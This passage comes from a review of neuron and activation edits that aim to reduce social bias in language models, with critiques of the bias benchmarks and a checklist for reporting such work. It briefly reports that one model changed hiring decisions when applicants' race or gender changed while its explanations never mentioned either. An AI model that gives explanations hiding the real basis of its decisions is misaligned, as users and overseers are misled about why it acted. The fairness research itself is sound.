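The effect was larger on WinoBias, where the model chooses a pronoun for a person in a given occupation. In Llama 3.2, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices fell from 91.4 percentage points to 18.7 with forward selection and 3.0 with backward selection. But fixing the same number of random coordinates also reduced the gap, to 53.6 and 56.6 points respectively. So about 40% to 50% of the reduction didn't depend on which coordinates the method chose. Lin and colleagues write that random selection doesn't reduce bias at all, which fits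 the forward settings in Llama 3.1 but not this result.

Instructing the model to be fair worked about as well as the edits. On BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, the right answer is "unknown" when the text doesn't say which person a question is about. Llama 3.1 answered 54.5% of these questions correctly at first, 74.5% after the backward edit and 75.1% with the instruction. When the text did contain the answer, the edit reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 89.0% and the instruction reduced it to 86.1%. In Llama 3.2, the instruction gave a slightly better average over both kinds of question than either edit did.

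An edit can also narrow the gap between groups by making the model less accurate for one of them. When Llama 3.1 predicted people's occupations from their biographies, backward selection reduced the difference between women's and men's true positive rates from 6.1 points to 1.4. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.6% for men but fell from 76.4% to 70.6% for women.

### Suppressing neurons only when bias appears

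Permanently zeroing a neuron also removes any useful function it has. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Context-aware Fairness Evaluation and Mitigation in LLMs*, therefore suppress neurons only when a conversation shows signs of bias. They published the work in the ACL Findings as *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026).

After each reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Claude as a second judge, gives the reply a bias score *S*. The method uses integrated gradients to find MLP neurons that contribute to bias in the current turn or carry it over from earlier ones. It also asks contrasting questions to estimate how strongly the model still holds the biased idea, which gives a memory score *C*. The two scores set a gate:

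$$g = \sigma(1.0\,S + 0.8\,C)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. If both scores range from 0 to 1, the gate ranges from 0.50 to 0.86, so it never closes by itself. Separate thresholds determine when suppression starts. The method then scales the selected activations down instead of deleting them, and reduces the suppression when signs of bias fade.

The attribution step is hard to reconstruct. GPT-3.5 scores finished text, so the score has no gradient with respect to the neurons of the model that generated the text. The gradients have to come from some other quantity, such as the probability of the model's own answer, and the selected neurons may depend on which quantity is used.

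Nadeem and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B on FairMT-Bench, a set of conversations that try to draw out bias over several turns. The figures below average their results over its six tasks and give the percentage of replies that the judges considered biased:

| Model | No edit | Permanent suppression | Suppression when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.8 | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 36.5 | 29.5 | 20.5 |

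Bias didn't fall in every test. It rose from 22.5% to 29.4% in Mistral on conversations that use jailbreak tricks, and from 26.1% to 29.1% in DeepSeek on tasks with a fixed answer format. On single questions with political statements, Mistral's score fell from 46.7% to 17.3% in English and from 75.8% to 31.0% in Pashto, but that test measures political leaning rather than discrimination against a group.

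The conditional method also did less damage than permanent suppression. It scored 0.93 for knowledge and 0.90 for coherence, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for permanent suppression. These results support the idea that the selected neurons have other uses. In a side test, suppressing 25 neurons had the largest effect on bias, while suppressing random neurons had only a small effect.

The main weakness is that GPT-3.5 helps to control the suppression and is also the main judge of the results. If it wrongly treats a phrase as biased, the method will learn where to suppress that phrase, and the final score will improve as a result. Human annotators checked 20% of the samples and agreed fairly well with one another, but using an independent judge for the final scores would be a better test.

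### Choosing neurons by correlation, gradient or intervention

"Bias" does not always mean social bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) mostly addresses spurious preferences in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as giving a higher score to an answer because it is long. Reducing these preferences can make a reward model more accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model discriminates less.

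The researchers suppressed neurons whose activations correlated strongly with the unwanted features, less than 2% of all neurons. These were mainly in early layers, whereas Liu and colleagues found most of theirs in the last three layers of BERT and RoBERTa. The reward models became less sensitive to several of the unwanted features without losing performance on the benchmarks. The researchers then used edited reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to label training data for chatbots. On two tests of quality, these chatbots performed comparably to chatbots trained with labels from a leading reward model with 70 billion parameters.

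The methods differ in how they choose units and in how much they change:

| Study | Basis for selection | Intervention | Units changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient of the gap between groups | Set to zero | About 1 to 15 per comparison in BERT |
| Voria and colleagues | Gradient of one group's probability | Set to zero | 13 to 18 per category, on average |
| Lin and colleagues | Gradient of entropy or divergence | Fixed at a constant | 10% to 30% of the final vector in Llama 3.1 |
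| Nadeem and colleagues | Gradient linked to a judged bias score | Scaled down when bias appears | 25 in a side test |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Correlation with unwanted features | Suppressed | Under 2% of neurons |

Unlike these methods, *NeuFair*, which Dasu and colleagues published in 2024, chooses neurons by measuring what happens when it switches them off. It works on classifiers that make decisions from tables of data, such as census records. It switches off a set of hidden neurons in a trained network, measures fairness and performance, then changes the set slightly and tries again. It usually keeps changes that help, but sometimes accepts a worse set so that the search doesn't get stuck. Dasu and colleagues reported fairer decisions with little or no loss of performance.

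This search tests whole sets of neurons, so it can find neurons that matter only in combination. The search is practical because a small classifier, unlike a large language model, runs quickly and has few neurons.

Researchers can also intervene on sparse autoencoder features instead of individual neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers used gradients to estimate which features affected its decisions, read the texts that activated those features, and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant to the profession.

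The classifier then did much better on biographies in which gender no longer matched profession. As a baseline, Marks and colleagues removed the same number of neurons instead of features. They chose the neurons using the balanced biographies, which the people judging the features didn't need, but removing neurons helped considerably less. This is expected if the model spreads information about gender over many neurons that also carry other information.

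## Judging whether a fairness edit worked

An edit can improve a bias score without making the model fairer. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) switched off neurons that react to demographic words in three small language models. Bias fell in some tests, rose in others and in one case changed direction. They report the failures as well as the successes, so their results help show what can go wrong.

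### A score without a sign

Their method starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word. One prompt reads "The Christian was applying for the job. The interviewer thought", and its partner has *Muslim* in place of *Christian*. The English set puts 14 pairs of words into five templates each, which makes 70 prompt pairs. They cover age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. The score of neuron *i* in layer *l* is

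$$\mathrm{BiasScore}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \mu\big(a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}\big) - \mu\big(a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}\big) \right|$$

Here *P* is the set of prompt pairs for one category, and μ is the neuron's average activation over all the tokens of a prompt. A neuron that averages 0.8 on the *Christian* prompt and 0.3 on the *Muslim* one scores 0.5 for that pair, and would score the same if the averages were swapped.

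Martra and colleagues then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Salamandra 2B, a model trained heavily on Spanish. Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, so 40 is less than 0.031% of them. The researchers report that this model kept 99.49% of its general ability on average.

The score ignores the model's answer, so it can't distinguish neurons that push towards a stereotype from neurons that push against it. (Voria and colleagues avoided this by scoring neurons on how much they promote the stereotyped group's name.) Suppose three neurons contribute +3, +2 and −4 to a stereotyped answer, and the score ranks them by size:

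| Neurons removed | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| The −4 neuron | +5 |
| The −4 and +3 neurons | +2 |
| All three | 0 |

Removing the top neuron makes the bias five times as large, and removing the next one brings it most of the way back. Removing only the +3 neuron would leave −2, a bias in the opposite direction. All three neurons affect the answer, so the problem is choosing them by size alone.

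Martra and colleagues propose adding a sign, using pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased response. That would help, but the sign of an activation difference isn't enough by itself, because a neuron that is more active for *Muslim* may raise or lower the probability of a hostile continuation, depending on its output vector and the later layers. Attribution patching includes this information because it multiplies the difference by a gradient.

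The score also counts reactions that can't affect the answer. As in the GPT-2 gender study, a last-layer neuron's reaction to an early word such as *Muslim* can't affect what the model writes at the end of the prompt. Yet the average score was highest in the last layer in all 30 combinations of model, language and category.

### What the edits did to religious bias

The main test was BBQ, a question-answering benchmark with 58,492 questions in nine categories, which Lin and colleagues also used. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives an example in which parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous like this one, so the right answer is "unknown". The other half add enough evidence to answer the question, such as the man's longer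 experience and the woman's bad reviews.

For *n* ambiguous questions with $n_s$ stereotyped answers and $n_c$ counter-stereotyped ones, the bias score is

$$s_{\text{amb}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2 n_s}{n_s + n_c} - 1\right) = \frac{n_s - n_c}{n}$$

*PakBBQ* (2025), a culturally adapted version of the benchmark, gives the first form, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) gives the second. The two forms are equal if all the counts come from the ambiguous questions. On the clear questions, the score is only the part in large brackets, which leaves out "unknown" answers. The ideal score is zero for both, and a negative score means the answers lean against the stereotype. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that studies calculate these scores differently, which limits comparisons between studies.

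BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so the percentages that Martra and colleagues report for their religion edits convert into numbers of answers:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous score | Surplus of stereotyped answers | Clear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 32 | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 30 | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 22 | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 40 | 6.62% |
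| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 36 | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 40 | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | 9 | −1.67% |

In the 1B model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on the ambiguous questions but increased it on the clear ones, and zeroing 40 increased both. In the 3B model, zeroing five neurons slightly increased both. Zeroing 20 removed most of the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on clear ones. Martra and colleagues consider this reversal their most direct evidence that the neurons matter.

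The pattern fits the three-neuron example, but chance could explain much of it. The reported results have no error bars. If an edit switched 60 of the 600 answers from one person to the other at random, the surplus would typically change by about 15, which is more than the changes of 8 and 10 in the 1B model. The change of 27 in the 3B model is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the largest in a long series of experiments. Zeroing 20 random neurons from the same layers would have been a useful comparison, but the reported results don't include one.

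They also note that the overall ambiguous and clear scores moved in opposite directions in six of eight edits to the 1B model. They take this as a sign that the neurons regulate bias instead of storing it. If the two scores moved independently, and each was as likely to rise as to fall, they would still move in opposite directions in six or more of the eight edits about 14% of the time.

The generated text shows the mixed effects more directly. Zeroing the same five "race" neurons changed a police officer's words to a Black man from "I'm going to shoot you" to "I'm going to have to search you". It also changed the ending of a story about a Latino family so that the neighbours start to hate them. The researchers chose these examples to show the range of effects, so we can't use them to estimate how often each kind occurs.

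### Does bias have circuits of its own?

Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability run on separable circuits, because the edits affected bias but not general ability. But the 99.49% figure comes from five benchmarks and four edits that each removed 5 or 20 neurons from the 1B model. They did not run these benchmarks after zeroing 40 neurons, or on the 3B model after the 20-neuron religion edit. That edit changed bias the most, and its effect on general ability is unknown.

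Retention percentages also make losses look small. The 1B model answers 32.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. If an edit wiped out the model's knowledge and left it guessing, it would still score 25%, which is 78% retention. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the five-neuron religion edit lowered accuracy by 0.77 points. The model retained 97.93% of its original score but lost about 6% of its lead over guessing.

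Even if a model kept all of its ability after the edit, that wouldn't show that bias and ability depend on separate circuits, because removing 20 of 131,072 neurons might do no measurable harm whichever 20 were chosen. A stronger case would need edits that reliably change bias, and a second set of neurons whose removal damages ability without changing bias. Han and colleagues tested their neuron sets across tasks in this way.

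The circuits for different kinds of bias are also less separate than Martra and colleagues claim. Among the top 1% of neurons in the 1B model on English prompts, the median overlap between two categories was 0.302 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one). They write that 66% to 88% of each category's neurons appear in no other category, but when two equally large sets have an overlap of 0.302, 46% of the neurons in each set are also in the other.

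Their account of the top-ranked neuron has a similar problem. Zeroing it alone barely changed the overall scores. They infer that the circuit compensated, but the neuron is in the last layer, so no later neuron could respond to its removal. It may contribute little to the answer, or other neurons may already have been pushing the answer in the same direction.

### Better scores without fairer treatment

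Here are four invented models, each tested on 100 ambiguous questions and 100 clear ones:

| Model | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | "Unknown" | Ambiguous score | Clear questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Never names anyone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Picks a person at random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Fairer | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0% | 80% |

The last three models have the same perfect bias score, but only one is an improvement. An edit could produce the second model by making both people's names less likely, so that the model always answers "unknown". The bias score for clear questions wouldn't reveal the damage, because it leaves out "unknown" answers. An edit could produce the third model by destroying the information in the text, as zeroing neuron B does in the loan network.

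The unedited Llama 3.2 1B already resembles the third model. It answered "unknown" to only 10.0% of the ambiguous questions and got 52.3% of the clear ones right, yet its overall ambiguous bias score was just 1.70%. When a model guesses this much, a small change in the score is weak evidence about fairness.

Accuracy on BBQ has a different weakness, which is that it can rise when a model gets better at reading comprehension, even if it is no less biased. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

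StereoSet, which Liu and colleagues used on BERT, has a combined score that penalises some of these failures. If LMS is the language score and SS is the stereotype score, then

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

ICAT falls from 68.8 to 28.3 after the edit that improved RoBERTa's stereotype score but ruined its language score, so it reveals the failure. But models with different trade-offs between bias and language ability can have the same ICAT. A model with a language score of 100 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 80, and so does a less coherent but unbiased model with scores of 80 and 50.

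A stereotype score of 50 doesn't guarantee neutrality either. A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the examples and strongly rejects it in the other half also scores 50. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, repeat further criticisms of StereoSet, including that its stereotypes reflect modern English-speaking cultures, that some sentences have spelling or grammar errors, and that some of the associations may be harmless.

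### When bias moves to another group

The five-neuron religion edit lowered the 1B model's religion score from 5.33% to 3.67%, but its overall ambiguous score rose from 1.70% to 2.15%. Bias must therefore have risen in other categories. When Martra and colleagues zeroed neurons selected for *age* in Salamandra, the religion score on a Spanish version of BBQ changed from −9.72% to −14.81%. The score moved further from zero, but anyone who read a lower score as less bias would count this as a success.

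Other ways of reducing bias have the same side effect. Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten language models. Two methods removed a direction from the activations, one in the penultimate layer and the other in the last five layers. The third edited weights, and the fourth added an instruction to the prompt. Each run targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers measured the effect on all four categories. ICAT improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for untargeted categories in 31.5%.

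Some of that harm is lost coherence rather than added stereotyping, since ICAT combines the two. The religion results are also fragile because they rest on only 78 examples, so one changed preference moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. Still, the results give little reason to expect an edit aimed at one category to leave the others unchanged.

Paraschou and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give the right answers to BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on the other categories. Combined accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions rose in every category, but large gains on the clear questions hid harmful spillover to some of the ambiguous ones. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and in Llama 3.1 8B it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

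Lower accuracy on ambiguous questions means the models named a person more often without evidence. It doesn't show whether they chose the stereotyped person, because the study didn't measure the direction of errors. Part of Mistral's overall gain may have come from learning the answer format, since its share of valid replies rose by about 5 to 11 points in most categories.

### From test questions to hiring decisions

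A model can pass a simple fairness test and still fail in the setting where people use it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. All prompts included an instruction not to discriminate.

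With short prompts, four open models showed a racial gap in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, the reverse of the bias many stereotype tests are designed to detect. Suppressing neurons to reduce stereotypes about women could therefore widen the gap in hiring.

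The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks edited directions instead of neurons. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of two groups on a separate, synthetic dataset. The difference between the averages, scaled by how much each coordinate normally varies, gives a direction $u_d$ for attribute *d*. The edit then changes each activation vector *v* to

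$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big(v \cdot u_d - b_d\big)\, u_d$$

where $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit moves every applicant to 2. It applies to race and gender together, at every layer and token.

This avoids the problem of the unsigned score. If the +3, +2 and −4 neurons all react to the same signal about group membership, neutralising that signal stops all three reactions, and nobody has to know which way each neuron pushes. The comparison is limited, though, because Karvonen and Marks did not test neuron edits and used much larger models than *Fairness Pruning* did.

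The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the direction came from a different dataset. The edit lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.10 points in Mistral and 3.71 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, so the replacement value matters here too.

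Closing the gap also changed how many people got an interview. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But Gemma's racial gap was 12 points, so its acceptance rate for the favoured race would have been only about 60% before the edit. The edit must therefore have made the model more lenient towards both races, which an employer would want to know.

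Interview rates can also be equal even when individual decisions depend on race. If ten applicants would get an interview only with a Black-associated name and ten others only with a White-associated name, the gap in interview rates is zero, yet 20 decisions depended on race. The study covers only Black and White applicants and two genders, and its prompts leave out much of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions.

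### New wording and further training

Edits to directions don't always carry over to new prompts or last through a long conversation. Karvonen and Marks describe how Nguyen and Tan (2025) used distributed alignment search to erase race information from two small models. Bias fell by about half, but the edits transferred poorly to other templates. Nadeem and colleagues report that steering methods reduced bias in single replies, but the bias came back over several turns, and repeated steering made the text less coherent.

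None of these studies tested whether an edit survives further training. The neurons deleted in *Fairness Pruning* should stay inactive, because the edit sets all their input and output weights to zero, which makes their gradients zero too. But other neurons could take on the same function during training, and the bias could return.

### What a credible report contains

Someone who claims that a neuron edit made a model fairer should report at least the following, all for the same edited model:

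- **Signed scores and counts.** Give the bias score before and after, with its formula and an error estimate, and state how many answers changed in each direction.
- **Every kind of answer.** Include "unknown" and irrelevant answers, and give accuracy separately for ambiguous questions, clear questions and each demographic group.
- **Untargeted categories.** Report each one separately, since an average can hide a loss.
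- **Ability.** Test the strongest edit as well as the mildest, and compare the results with guessing.
- **Alternatives.** Compare the edit with removing similar neurons at random, and with simply instructing the model to be fair.
- **The intended use.** Test new wording, longer conversations and the actual decision. Change only the person's group, then report both the gap between groups and the number of individual decisions that changed.
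- **Later changes.** Repeat the tests after any further training.
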